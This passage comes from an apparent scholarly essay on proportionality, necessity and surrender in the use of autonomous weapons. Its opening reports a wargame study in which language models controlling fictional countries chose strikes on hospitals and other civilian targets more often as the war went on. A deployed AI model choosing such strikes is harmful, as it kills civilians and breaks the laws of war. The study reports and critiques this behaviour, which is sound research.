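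Each simulation began with a surprise attack by a fictional country, Oceana, on its neighbour Eastland. Copies of the same model controlled all six countries, and the war lasted 14 turns. In each turn, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, not counting messages, which were unlimited. Half the actions on the list were strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or power station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital. The others included peace talks, sanctions and patrols. Each model played 30 times, with ten games set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

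Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and gave each type of target a harm score. The score is the average number of civilians killed in three real attacks on similar places, chosen from the deadliest of the past decade. The score is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The last two columns show the average score of the civilian and dual-use strikes in the first four turns and in the last five.

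| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average harm score, turns 1–4 | Average harm score, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Six countries with three actions each over 14 turns could take up to 252 actions, so civilian strikes were a small share of what the models could have done. They are still notable because the models chose them from a list with plain descriptions. The attack on the refugee camp, for example, was described as causing extensive civilian harm. Gemini 2.5 chose significantly fewer civilian strikes than Llama 3.1, but GPT-4o's count did not differ significantly from either. The region made little difference to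 civilian strikes.

All three models became more destructive as the war went on. The share of simulations that included a strike on a civilian target rose from 2.5% on an average early turn to 25.3% on an average late turn. For Llama 3.1, the late figure was 47.3%. These strikes partly explain why the harm scores rose, since civilian targets had by far the highest scores. The rise is therefore partly a failure of distinction, because an attack on a hospital that has kept its protection is unlawful whatever advantage the attacker expects.

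Drinkall acknowledges the limits of the design. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The harm scores are useful for comparing models but do not predict deaths. The study did not compare the models with human officers. OpenAI and Google have also since released several newer generations of their models, which may behave quite differently.

The experiment's biggest limitation for proportionality is that it did not vary the military value of the targets. A power station had a harm score of 10 whether it supplied an air defence network or nothing of military importance. Strikes on military targets had no harm score, so an attack on an airbase in the middle of a town would not have affected the averages. The results therefore cannot show whether the models accepted less civilian harm when there was less to gain.

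A researcher could test that with a simple change to the design, giving a model the same bridge, with the same number of people living beside it, once before an enemy brigade crosses and once after the brigade has gone. A model that took account of military advantage would strike much less often in the second case, while one whose decisions depended only on the type of target and the number of expected deaths would treat the two cases alike.

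## One strike or the whole operation: what proportionality is measured over

An attack may contain many strikes, and a commander can apply the proportionality rule to each strike or to all of them together. The choice matters most for strikes of little military value. If the commander assesses a strike on an unimportant truck by itself, one likely civilian death may be enough to rule it out. If the same strike is part of an attack that also destroys a rocket launcher, the attack as a whole may easily satisfy the rule without anyone assessing the value of destroying the truck.

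### Five strikes and five deaths

Suppose an autonomous weapon can make five strikes, and the user expects each to kill one civilian. Each strike contributes to the mission's aim independently, so the user can add up their military advantages. Assume, for illustration only, that one civilian death is excessive unless the strike yields at least 15 units of military advantage.

| Strike | Advantage | Passes alone? | Total advantage so far | Deaths so far | Advantage per death so far |
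|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Yes | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | Yes | 85 | 2 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 10 | No | 95 | 3 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 99 | 4 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 1 | No | 100 | 5 | 20 |

The five strikes together bring 20 units of advantage per death, so the attack as a whole passes, but each of the last three strikes fails if the user judges it alone. Leaving those three out would lose 15% of the advantage and avoid 60% of the deaths.

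The attack as a whole passes because the first two strikes exceed the required 15 units of advantage per death by a total of 55 units, while the last three fall short by a total of 30. The attack would still pass with a sixth strike that was worth 1 unit and killed another civilian, since the average would be 16.8 units per death.

Suppose the weapon's software selects the plan with the greatest total advantage, provided the whole attack brings at least 15 units per death. The two best strikes score 85 and all five score 100. Both plans meet the condition, so the software selects all five. A human commander under the same limit could still decide that the last unit of advantage was not worth a life, but the software will include any strike that raises the score and keeps the average at 15 or more. If the limit applied to each strike, the software would stop after two.

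The problem gets worse as the main target becomes more important. If the first strike were worth 600, the software could follow the two best strikes with 42 more, each worth 1 and each killing a civilian, before the average fell below 15.

### What states have declared

Several states nevertheless insist on judging the advantage of an attack as a whole. *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists such declarations by Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom. The declarations date from 1986, when Belgium and Italy ratified the treaty, to 2002, when Britain extended it to its overseas territories.

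Most of these states define military advantage in nearly the same words, as what the attacker expects to gain from the attack "considered as a whole" and "not only" from single parts of it. The word "only" allows a commander to consider the parts as well. Canada and Spain omit it, which seems to leave less room for judging a single strike on its own, though one missing word is weak evidence of what a government intended.

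Canada, France and Spain also apply this reading to the definition of a military objective. On their view, an object whose destruction would bring almost no advantage by itself may still be a lawful target if destroying it is part of an attack that brings a definite advantage. Australia and New Zealand add that the attacker must expect in good faith that the attack will make a relevant and proportional contribution to its objective. That condition also applies to the attack as a whole, so it would not necessarily exclude the fifth strike in the example.

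The United States has not ratified the treaty, but under its *Law of War Manual*, commanders may also look beyond a single strike when assessing its military advantage, as far as the strategy of the whole war. Coble's article for the Lieber Institute gives the example of an operation that includes several simultaneous air strikes on the enemy's communications. The commander may consider each strike's advantage in the context of the whole operation.

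This makes sense because a commander who wants to silence an enemy headquarters cannot sensibly value one radio mast without considering the others. But the declarations don't define where an attack begins and ends. If a whole war counted as one attack, one successful offensive could make up for many pointless strikes. The American manual does not endorse that kind of averaging, but a reference to the strategy of a whole war does little to define an attack's limits.

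A commander who counts the advantage of the whole attack has to count its civilian harm too. The statements about advantage also leave out that harm, so a careless reader might compare the advantage of the whole attack with the harm from one strike. In the example, this would mean weighing all 100 units of advantage against six deaths for each strike, even though the five strikes would kill 30 people in total, which is 3.3 units per death.

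### When strikes belong together

The ICRC's position paper treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when the user activates the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about what an attack is and how long it lasts. It points to a treaty on landmines that applies several of the usual rules on attack from the moment somebody lays the mine.

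The ICRC accepts that a user may sometimes consider several of these strikes together, possibly along with strikes by other weapons. But the larger attack must be "a finite event with defined limits", and the strikes must be suitably related. Strikes would be suitably related if they were all meant to destroy a single composite military objective, such as an air defence system with many radars and launchers.

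In the ICRC's example, a force sends loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a complex air attack on the system they belong to. The user still has to assess whether each strike is proportionate, but may judge its military advantage in light of the whole attack. If a strike is not part of a larger attack in this way, it has to be justified by its own advantage.

Whether strikes belong together depends on the user's plan, which the weapon's sensors cannot detect. If ten radar-hunting Harpies clear a route for bombers, their strikes belong together. If the same ten circle over a region and hit any radar that transmits, the strikes may have nothing in common except the target profile.

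If the five strikes in the table are unrelated, three of them would be unlawful. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, so the user may not activate the weapon unless something prevents it from making those three.

This requirement also rules out averaging over strikes that might happen. Suppose the weapon can strike only once and is equally likely to meet any of the five targets first. Activating it looks acceptable because the expected advantage is 20 for one expected death, but three of the five possible strikes would fail the proportionality test. Commanders do act on probabilities, for example when they fire at a truck that may turn out to be empty. But here the user already knows which targets are not worth a civilian life, and could tell the weapon to ignore them.

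The ICRC's position is influential but does not bind states, and the idea of a composite objective is easy to apply too broadly. A planner could describe every lorry in an enemy army as part of one objective called its transport system. The ICRC doesn't say how to tell whether targets are really connected or only grouped under one label.

### Strikes that matter only together

Judging each strike alone can also go wrong, as a different set of five strikes shows. Suppose bombers need a route covered by five radars, any one of which can direct missiles at them. Destroying all five opens the route and is worth 100. If any radar survives, each one destroyed is worth only 2. Each strike will again kill one civilian.

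The totals are the same as before, 100 units and five deaths. But a commander who assessed the first strike alone would see a gain of 2 units for one death and never begin. The route would stay closed, even though opening it would bring 20 units per death.

The planner can tell the two cases apart by removing one strike from the plan and measuring the lost advantage, which is the strike's marginal military value when S includes the plan's other strikes. Leaving one radar standing reduces the value of the attack from 100 to 8, so each strike is worth 92. In the first example, leaving out the fifth strike reduces the value by only 1. The ICRC does not set out this test, but it is a sensible way to value one strike in light of the whole attack. It would also expose the planner with the transport system, because leaving out one lorry among thousands would usually change nothing.

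Passing this test is not enough, because the planner also has to check the attack as a whole. The five radar strikes are each worth 92 to the plan, but together they are worth 100, not 460. If each were likely to kill six civilians, every strike would pass at 15.3 units per death, but the whole attack would be likely to kill 30 civilians for 100 units, or 3.3 per death.

The planner also has to remove strikes one at a time and recalculate after each removal. In the earlier example of two bridges on one supply road, removing either strike from a plan to destroy both loses nothing, but removing both strikes loses all 50 units.

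An attack that works only if every part succeeds also needs reliable weapons. If each strike has a 95% chance of destroying its radar, the expected advantage is about 79 units, or 15.8 per death. At 90%, it is about 62 units, or 12.4 per death, and the attack fails the test before it starts. The plan can also fail partway through. If one radar moves away after the second strike, the bombers can't use the route and each remaining strike is worth only 2 units, but a weapon that does not receive this information will keep attacking.

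### Advantage that comes only at the end

Some operations bring almost no advantage until the end. Strikes on railway bridges, for example, may make no difference at the front for weeks, until the enemy runs short of shells. If the commander had to show a gain from each strike on the day it was made, the plan would look worthless.

A distant gain can be used to justify almost any attack. A commander with a real plan against the railways should be able to say which bridges matter, what their loss will do and roughly when. That would satisfy the ICRC's demand for defined limits. The advantage must also be relatively close, and people could disagree about whether several weeks is too long. A plan to wear the enemy down has no such limits. In Vietnam, Westmoreland could count every enemy death as progress towards a crossover point that was still to come.

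Judging strikes separately, by contrast, can miss harm that builds up. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) warns that a series of attacks, each proportionate in the attacker's view, could conceal a broader indirect attack on civilians. This could happen even if every strike were assessed honestly. Ten officers might each credit their own strike with silencing the same radio network. Or a city might cope with losing one electricity substation but not eight, so the eighth strike does far more harm than the first. The ICRC counts indirect harm of this kind when it is reasonably foreseeable.

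Traditional just war theory, the body of moral thought about when and how people may fight, requires both the war as a whole and each individual act of war to be proportionate, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (2016).

### Whether harm already done counts

When an attack lasts for hours or days, someone may have to decide whether to continue after it has killed civilians. Philosophers disagree about whether those deaths should affect the decision. They have mostly discussed whole wars with a just cause, whereas the law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides, whatever their causes.

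McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, imagines a war whose aim would justify killing 1,000 innocent people as a side effect. The army has killed 1,000 and achieved nothing, but now has good evidence that it can succeed if it kills 500 more. On the Quota View, 1,000 deaths is the limit for the whole war, so the army must stop, even if success would involve only one more death. On the Prospective View, only future harm counts, so the army may continue.

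McMahan was drawn to the Quota View but gave it up, largely because of arguments by the philosopher Victor Tadros. In one case in McMahan's article, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it on to a track where it will kill one. Suppose saving the five could justify killing two people but not three. The bystander pulls the switch, which malfunctions and kills two people nearby. The bystander then repairs the switch and can try again.

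On the Quota View, a second attempt is wrong because it would bring the total to three. But the choice is again between one death and five. If a stranger arrived and repaired the switch, the two earlier deaths would hardly oblige the stranger to let the five die. McMahan sees no reason the answer should depend on who pulls the switch.

The main objection to judging proportionality only by future harms and benefits is that an army could restart the count after every failure and kill without limit. McMahan replies that a government whose forecasts keep failing is probably incompetent or biased, so each failure is a reason to trust the next forecast less. Continuing would therefore soon be disproportionate even on this view. If the forecasts really were sound, McMahan accepts that continuing could be proportionate however many attempts had failed. For example, an attempt to save a life that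 costs a penny and has a 99.99% chance of success is worth making even after ten billion failures.

*Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence* (Uzan, 2020) cites Cécile Fabre's objection that discounting earlier deaths would deprive proportionality of most of its force. It also cites Darrel Moellendorf, who holds that a death should count the same whether it comes at the beginning or the end of a war.

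Seth Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, looks for a middle position, using the case of a trolley heading for five people and a switch that works only some of the time. When the switch fails, the trolley kills one person, loops round and heads for the five again. If the switch has a 99.9% chance of working, it seems absurd to refuse a second try because the first killed somebody, but if the chance is 50%, it seems wrong to keep trying forever. Lazar's Discount View is that the reasons for pursuing an aim get weaker as the costs mount, but never fall below a minimum. He adds that the puzzle also arises for particular actions within a war.

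Uzan puts these views on one scale, using a classification from Tadros (2018), in *Past Killings and Proportionality in War*:

deaths still allowed = original limit − (deaths so far × x)

The Quota View sets x at 100%, the Prospective View sets it at zero, and the Discount View sets it somewhere in between. Tadros's fourth category, Addition, makes x negative, so past deaths count in favour of going on. It assumes that victory can partly redeem the loss of those who died for it. McMahan has some sympathy with this as a reason to fight enemy soldiers, but gives it little or no weight as a justification for killing innocent people.

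The law's wording fits the Prospective View fairly well, since "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage both lie in the future. But a state that judges the attack as a whole has a reason to keep counting the earlier deaths, because it also counts the advantage from the earlier strikes.

### A weapon midway through its mission

Suppose an autonomous weapon with many munitions has the sole task of destroying a launcher worth 100 units. The user counts each civilian death as 15 units, and so would accept at most six deaths. Each strike has a 50% chance of destroying the launcher and will probably kill one civilian. After six strikes, the launcher is undamaged and six civilians are dead. If the odds have not changed, destroying it will take two more strikes on average, which will probably kill two more civilians.

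| View | Weight of past deaths (x) | Deaths still allowed | May the weapon continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 100% | 0 | No |
| Discount, high weight | 80% | 1.2 | No |
| Discount, low weight | 50% | 3 | Yes |
| Prospective | 0% | 6 | Yes |
| Addition | −20% | 7.2 | Yes |

But the odds probably have changed. If the chance of a hit were 50%, six misses in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. More likely, the enemy is jamming the weapon or the launcher is a decoy. Once the estimated chance of success falls below 15%, the next strike is worth less than 15 units for one death, and even under the Prospective View the weapon would have to stop.

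McMahan's answer to the objection about endless restarts therefore depends on somebody learning from the failures. A commander would probably become suspicious after six misses. A weapon with a fixed figure of 50% in its software would calculate the same answer after sixty misses as after six, and would stop only when it ran out of munitions. For such a weapon, a quota is a useful safeguard even if McMahan's philosophical argument is right.

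When the weapon is succeeding, the view that counts only future strikes becomes the stricter one. In the first example, the weapon has made its two best strikes, gaining 85 units and killing two people. The remaining three would add 15 units and kill three more people. That is 5 units per death, so on this view the weapon should stop. But a quota based on the full 100 units allows six deaths, and all five strikes would kill only five people, so the weapon could continue.

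The Prospective View is usually the more permissive one because philosophers tend to discuss failing wars, in which a lot of past harm has achieved nothing. When an attack has already gained most of what it can, ignoring the past makes further strikes harder to justify, because most of the advantage no longer counts. Defenders of a quota can accept this, since a quota is a ceiling and doesn't entitle an army to kill up to it. But a system that maximises a score and is limited only by the quota will keep striking as long as its score rises and deaths stay below the ceiling.

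A person who directs each strike can think about this after the second one. In the ICRC's view, instructions that a user gives before an attack are not a sufficient precaution by themselves, because the duty to call off a disproportionate attack continues while it is under way. If the user can still communicate with the weapon, the user can compare the next 15 units with the next three deaths. Otherwise, the user must make that comparison before launch, without knowing how the first two strikes turn out.

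## Killing combatants for little military gain

The proportionality rule protects only civilians, so it does not apply to a strike that endangers only enemy soldiers. In such a strike, the rule does not prevent an autonomous weapon from killing soldiers after their deaths have stopped mattering to the operation. Any objection has to rest on necessity, the principle that force must serve a military purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether necessity limits the force an attacker may use against an individual soldier, and philosophers disagree about whether it should.

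### Twelve stragglers

Suppose a force has beaten an enemy company and taken the valley the company was defending. Twelve survivors are walking back to their own lines through a forest, with no civilians for miles. Most still carry rifles, and none has surrendered. The armed drones that the user activated that morning to destroy the company are still in the air. Their objective function adds one for each soldier killed, including these survivors, even though killing them now would contribute very little to the mission's aim of taking the valley.

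Soldiers on foot would probably let some of the twelve go, because searching a forest is tiring and dangerous and their commander needs them elsewhere. A drone does not get tired or afraid, so it can keep searching until its battery runs out.

People have made similar choices without autonomous weapons. *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (Blum, 2010) describes the American attack in 1991 on a convoy of Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait. Reporters named the road the Highway of Death, although fewer people died than the thousands first reported. The attack sickened some military officers, but most lawyers would say that retreating troops who have not surrendered are still lawful targets.

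### What the law usually allows

On the same reading, the drones may kill all twelve stragglers. Soldiers are targets because of their status, so an attacker may kill them while they are asleep, bathing or running away, without warning them or trying to take them alive. They gain protection only when they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become too badly hurt to defend themselves.

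Blum gives an example from Bosnia. In 1993 Bosnian Serb soldiers fired mortars at Bosnian soldiers who were playing football, and killed and injured civilians nearby. An international tribunal found the commanders guilty of harming the civilians, but found nothing unlawful in targeting the players.

Objects get more protection than soldiers in this respect. The law requires that destroying an object offer a definite military advantage at the time, but it presumes that killing a soldier does. Blum points out that a tank on display in a Washington museum is not a lawful target, but a soldier working there as a guide is.

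### The dispute over necessary force

*Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) traces the idea that necessity limits the use of force back to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who condemned acts of war that did nothing to win a disputed right or end the war and only displayed one side's strength. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states agreed that disabling as many men as possible was enough to weaken an enemy's forces.

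The modern argument began with Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which the ICRC published in 2009. Under its Recommendation IX, force against a lawful human target "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". The guidance draws on Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, who wrote that soldiers should capture an enemy instead of wounding him, and wound him instead of killing him, if the result would be the same. The guidance is not binding and does not require attackers to take any extra risk. The restriction carries most weight where they control the area.

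How this applies to the stragglers depends on the purpose. If it was to take the valley, no further force is necessary. If it was to leave the enemy with twelve fewer soldiers, killing them achieves it, and the guidance does not require sending a patrol to face their rifles in order to capture them. Somebody therefore has to decide what the next strike is for, and the user can avoid that decision if the score simply counts dead soldiers.

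Several of the ICRC's expert advisers objected to the guidance. In *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, describes withdrawing his name after reading the final draft. The ICRC then published the guidance without naming any participants. The best-known criticism came from W. Hays Parks, a US colonel whose work greatly influenced legal thinking on civilians who take part in fighting, according to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Parks argued that the ICRC lacked the mandate and expertise to write such a rule, and that Pictet's idea had been dormant for almost four decades. He held that soldiers could lawfully be attacked at any time and in any place.

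Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, acknowledges that much of the conventional wisdom rests on Parks's analysis, but thinks Parks was wrong. Goodman argues that the 1977 treaty's ban on weapons and methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering prohibits manifestly unnecessary killing. In one of Goodman's examples, soldiers who have cleared a town find an enemy fighter trapped at the bottom of a well with a handgun but no food. Their officer has them drop three grenades down the well, although they are in no hurry. Goodman would forbid this because waiting would have put the man out of action at no risk to anyone.

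Critics dispute Goodman's reading of the ban, for which he cited Henri Meyrowitz, a scholar who wrote about unnecessary suffering. In Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013), Kevin Jon Heller objected that Meyrowitz was discussing weapons that disable a soldier and also make death from the wounds inevitable after the battle, not the choice to kill instead of capture. *Goodman Responds to Heller on Capture v. Kill* (2013) answers by citing what Meyrowitz wrote about shelling defeated, encircled or retreating troops. That is close to the case of the stragglers, though one scholar's view is weak evidence of what states agreed to.

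The critics have a better argument in the treaty's wording. Schmitt points out that the duty to choose the target that endangers civilians least has no counterpart for enemy soldiers. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) argue in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* that attackers may use lethal force as a first resort against identified enemy fighters until those fighters are *hors de combat*.

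In *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), a reply to Goodman, Schmitt finds no duty to wound or capture instead of killing, and notes that soldiers rarely have the chance to wound an enemy deliberately. But he would treat fighters as *hors de combat* once the other side has effectively captured them, even if they have not surrendered. The man in the well would presumably qualify, so Schmitt and Goodman would often reach the same result.

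A straggler walking freely through the forest with a rifle has not been effectively captured. It is less clear whether the same is true of a straggler who has thrown away his rifle and is sitting exhausted in a clearing with a drone overhead. He cannot escape or hurt anybody, but nobody has custody of him. Goodman and Schmitt were writing about soldiers who could walk over and take a prisoner, and their rules are hard to apply when only a drone is present, which can kill him but not detain him.

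### What armies do

Armed forces often show more restraint than the permissive reading requires. Goodman gives several examples:

- In 2003 British troops carrying arms on duty had a card that let them open fire only at someone who was endangering life, and only if there was no other way to prevent it.
- In 2006 Israel's High Court held that forces must always consider arresting a civilian who has joined the fighting, even at some risk to soldiers.
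- In 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that the administration had an "unqualified preference" for capturing suspected terrorists.

No expert in the ICRC's consultations thought it appropriate for a commander to kill unarmed enemies whom soldiers could clearly capture without undue risk. But a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and the critics regard these examples as policy rather than law. Capturing a suspected terrorist also brings intelligence, which was one of Brennan's reasons for preferring capture.

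For ordinary battle, the evidence favours the critics. Blum quotes a US Army manual from 2000 that lets troops fire on every identified enemy target, whether or not it is an immediate threat. A British manual from 2004 defines necessity as the force needed to make the enemy submit as early as possible "with the minimum expenditure of life and resources", but the definition does not specify whether enemy lives count. All of this evidence dates from 2013 or earlier. It shows that armies commonly take prisoners when it is easy and safe, but it gives weak support to a legal duty to do so and almost none to a duty to spare armed soldiers retreating through a forest.

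### The naked soldier

The law may permit a killing that is still morally wrong. Philosophers often discuss this using a story from Robert Graves's memoir of the First World War. Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath, disliked the idea of shooting a naked man and handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer concluded, with some discomfort, that such a soldier is a legitimate target.

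The usual defence of that conclusion treats war as a kind of bargain. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, and in return they give up their own protection from attack. They regain it by surrendering or becoming unable to fight. A soldier who undresses to wash has done neither of these things, and the same is true of the stragglers walking home, so the enemy may shoot them.

Graves's reluctance did not save the German, but such reluctance must save some soldiers, particularly when killing them would achieve nothing. A drone has no equivalent unless its designers or user provide one.

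Blum rejects the idea that all soldiers are always fair game. The argument has four premises:

- The permission to kill soldiers depends on military necessity, so it is only as strong as the contribution their deaths make to winning.
- Killing as many ordinary soldiers as possible does less to end wars than it used to, and many soldiers now do jobs that resemble civilian work.
- If a soldier's death brings little military benefit, necessity no longer easily justifies it, and the killing may amount to cruelty.
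- Advanced armies already collect information about individuals in order to tell fighters from civilians, and they could use it to tell dangerous soldiers from harmless ones.

Blum therefore proposes two changes to the law, and a 2017 chapter with the same title repeats them. The presumption that a soldier is a target would no longer hold if the soldier posed no real threat. Attackers would also have to capture or disable enemies rather than kill them when feasible.

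Blum's premise about modern wars is the most open to challenge. Blum wrote it when American forces were fighting insurgents, and it fits the war in Ukraine less well. Both armies there need infantry to hold a long front, and Ukraine's president has set a monthly target for Russian losses. A few stragglers could matter more in such a war, especially if they have skills that are hard to replace.

The political theorist Janina Dill objects that rules based on how dangerous each soldier is would be too vague and complex for troops to apply. In *A Comment on Janina Dill's "Should International Law Ensure the Moral Acceptability of War?"* (Opinio Juris, 2013), Blum shares the concern about young soldiers making split-second decisions, but answers that modern battlefields already require complicated judgements about targets. The objection is weaker for autonomous weapons, because their user can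 decide before launch what the drones should do about a beaten enemy, and usually has more time than a soldier under fire. Goodman likewise suggests that the law could hold planners to a higher standard than individual soldiers.

### Necessity as a marginal test

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more exact account of necessity in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). He argues that a harmful act is necessary only if the extra protection it brings, compared with each less harmful alternative, justifies its extra harm. Killing the stragglers may therefore be unnecessary, even if it is better than doing nothing, when another option would achieve nearly as much with fewer deaths.

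Suppose, using invented numbers, that each straggler who gets home has a 50% chance of returning to the front, and that those who return will each kill an average of 0.2 friendly soldiers before the war ends. Each escape then leads to an average of 0.1 friendly deaths. The user could let all twelve go, have the drones kill them all, or have a drone with a loudspeaker tell them to drop their rifles and walk to a waiting patrol. If the user chooses the third option, eight comply, three open fire and are killed, and one escapes. The risk to the patrol adds 0.2 expected friendly deaths.

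| Option | Stragglers killed | Friendly soldiers expected to die, now or later |
|---|---|---|
| Let them go | 0 | 1.2 |
| Call on them to surrender | 3 | 0.3 |
| Kill them all | 12 | 0 |

A commander might accept up to 15 enemy deaths to save one friendly soldier. Killing all the stragglers rather than letting them go takes ten enemy lives for each friendly life saved, which seems acceptable. But killing them all rather than calling on them to surrender results in nine more deaths and saves only 0.3 more friendly lives. That is 30 deaths for each life saved, twice the commander's limit.

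The result depends on enemy lives having some value. Lazar's account weighs harms morally, so harm to a soldier who fights for an unjust cause might count for less. If the stragglers' lives counted for nothing, the slightest benefit would justify killing them. Few people believe that enemy lives count for nothing, and a commander who did would have no moral reason to take prisoners.

### Reasons for killing them anyway

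The table already allows for the possibility that the stragglers will fight again, but the estimate could easily be too low. If they were expert drone pilots who would each kill two friendly soldiers after returning to the front, killing them all would cause only 7.5 deaths for each life saved compared with the offer of surrender, and the commander could approve it. If the war were about to end, however, killing them would prevent almost no future fighting.

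The danger that someone will fight again cannot by itself justify killing them, because the law protects wounded soldiers who will recover and prisoners who may go home in an exchange. It even protects aircrew who parachute from a disabled aircraft over their own territory and could soon be flying again, although Blum regards that rule as an anomaly left over from the early admiration for pilots.

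The offer of surrender may also fail. The stragglers might hide when they hear the loudspeaker, or there might be no patrol close enough to collect them. Without a patrol, the commander can only let them go or kill them, and this commander would kill them. But a drone can make the offer first and strike later, while a soldier who calls out gives away a position and may be shot. The user may also be responsible for the lack of a patrol. Goodman makes a similar point about planners who leave their soldiers no option except excessive force.

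Taking prisoners can lead to deaths elsewhere, because a patrol escorting eight prisoners cannot help a battalion under attack in the next valley. Drones hunting the twelve stragglers cannot help either, so if the battalion needs the drones, that is a reason to leave the stragglers alone. Prisoners can also be valuable, which is why Ukraine's points scheme rewards crews more for capturing soldiers than for killing them.

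### A weapon with no life to protect

Self-defence is one of the usual reasons for killing an enemy soldier, but a drone with no crew has only itself to protect. Wood bases an argument on this difference in *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020). Wood accepts, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons will aim better than people, process information faster and take risks to be sure of a target, as their supporters expect.

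To win a battle, an army has to stop enemy soldiers from fighting, but it does not always have to kill them. If a robot is as accurate and expendable as its supporters expect, it could usually disable enemy soldiers, for example by shooting at their legs. Designing it to kill instead would cause harm without any military benefit. Wood concludes that such a weapon would probably violate the treaty's ban on unnecessary suffering. If killing were necessary, the robot could request a person's permission.

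Wood concedes that the objection from necessity would fail if lethal robots proved more effective. But because the treaty requires states to review new weapons, Wood puts the burden on states to show that lethality brings a real advantage and that a machine needs to make the decision to kill without a person.

The legal part of the argument is open to doubt. The ban covers weapons "of a nature to" cause unnecessary suffering, such as bullets that explode inside the body, and it is not obvious that an ordinary bullet becomes such a weapon when a machine aims it well. Wood answers that an autonomous weapon's targeting software is part of the weapon, while a soldier's judgement is not part of the rifle. If so, a shot that would be lawful for a soldier could be unlawful when a robot fires it.

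Shooting at the legs might not help the stragglers much. Wood acknowledges that a wound can kill if treatment is slow to arrive, and a beaten company scattered through a forest probably has no medics. An ICRC project that Wood cites proposed that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if more than 25% of its victims die in the field or more than 5% die in hospital. A drone that wounded people and flew on could exceed the 25% limit even if every shot was aimed to wound. Many current drones also carry explosives, which cannot be aimed at the legs, although Wood suggests arming small drones with light guns instead.

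Wood would also let an operator give blanket permission for a robot to use whatever force it considers appropriate. If the operator gave that permission in the morning, while the company was still defending the valley, the stragglers would be no safer in the evening. To protect them, the permission would have to lapse once the valley had fallen.

In a 2022 article, Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo also connect necessity with a requirement to use minimal force. They argue that debates about autonomous weapons have neglected this requirement, and with it the obligations combatants have to one another. Saxon thinks people should make the decision whenever military necessity and humanity conflict, but would allow more automatic responses in close combat. The twelve stragglers are a clear case for a human decision, since they are moving away slowly and nobody has to respond within seconds.

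### Surrender, wounds and denial of quarter

Once a straggler surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, the drones must not attack that person, even if the strike would have been lawful a few seconds earlier. The ICRC doubts that weapons relying on sensors and general target profiles can reliably recognise when this has happened.

States have not agreed on a signal for surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a request to talk. On a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one preparing to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, wave their arms in pain or move towards the enemy to get help. An attacker may lawfully kill a sleeping soldier but not one left unconscious by a wound, and both may appear on a heat camera as a warm shape on the ground.

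Using many weapons makes occasional errors more dangerous. Suppose each drone has a 95% chance of recognising that a wounded soldier is out of the fight, and that the drones' errors are independent. The soldier has a 95% chance of surviving one drone, but only a 60% chance if ten fly over before help arrives, and 36% if twenty do. Drones with identical software would probably make the same mistakes, so each further pass would add less danger than these figures suggest, but a soldier lying in a position that the software misread would have very little chance of surviving.

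An objective function that rewards deaths adds to the problem, because drones can score higher by returning to kill a wounded soldier, unless their software detects the injury and prevents the strike.

The law also forbids denying quarter, which includes ordering that there be no survivors or fighting on that basis. The ICRC warns that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons may violate this rule if the weapons cannot recognise a clear surrender or a defenceless person and hold their fire. It considers the risk greatest with swarms or other large-scale use, because the user could expect many strikes on people who were already out of the fight.

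Artillery shells cannot recognise surrender either, and armies may lawfully fire them at soldiers who would have given up given the chance. But a gun crew usually fires at a position without seeing the individuals in it, whereas the drones in the forest select one person at a time, and that person may already have their hands up. The ICRC says only that such use "may" amount to denial of quarter, depending on the circumstances. A user who expected the drones to recognise surrender might have a defence. A user who knew they could not, and left them attacking until none of the twelve was moving, would have a much weaker one.

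## Design and operating limits that screen out low-value attacks

The drones over the forest would keep hunting the twelve stragglers because neither their software nor their orders included a condition for stopping. Designers can build such a condition into the objective function or the software around it, and users can restrict where, when and how often a weapon strikes. Some of these limits depend on a strike's marginal military value, while others only reduce the number of strikes a weapon can make, useful or not.

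### A price for each munition

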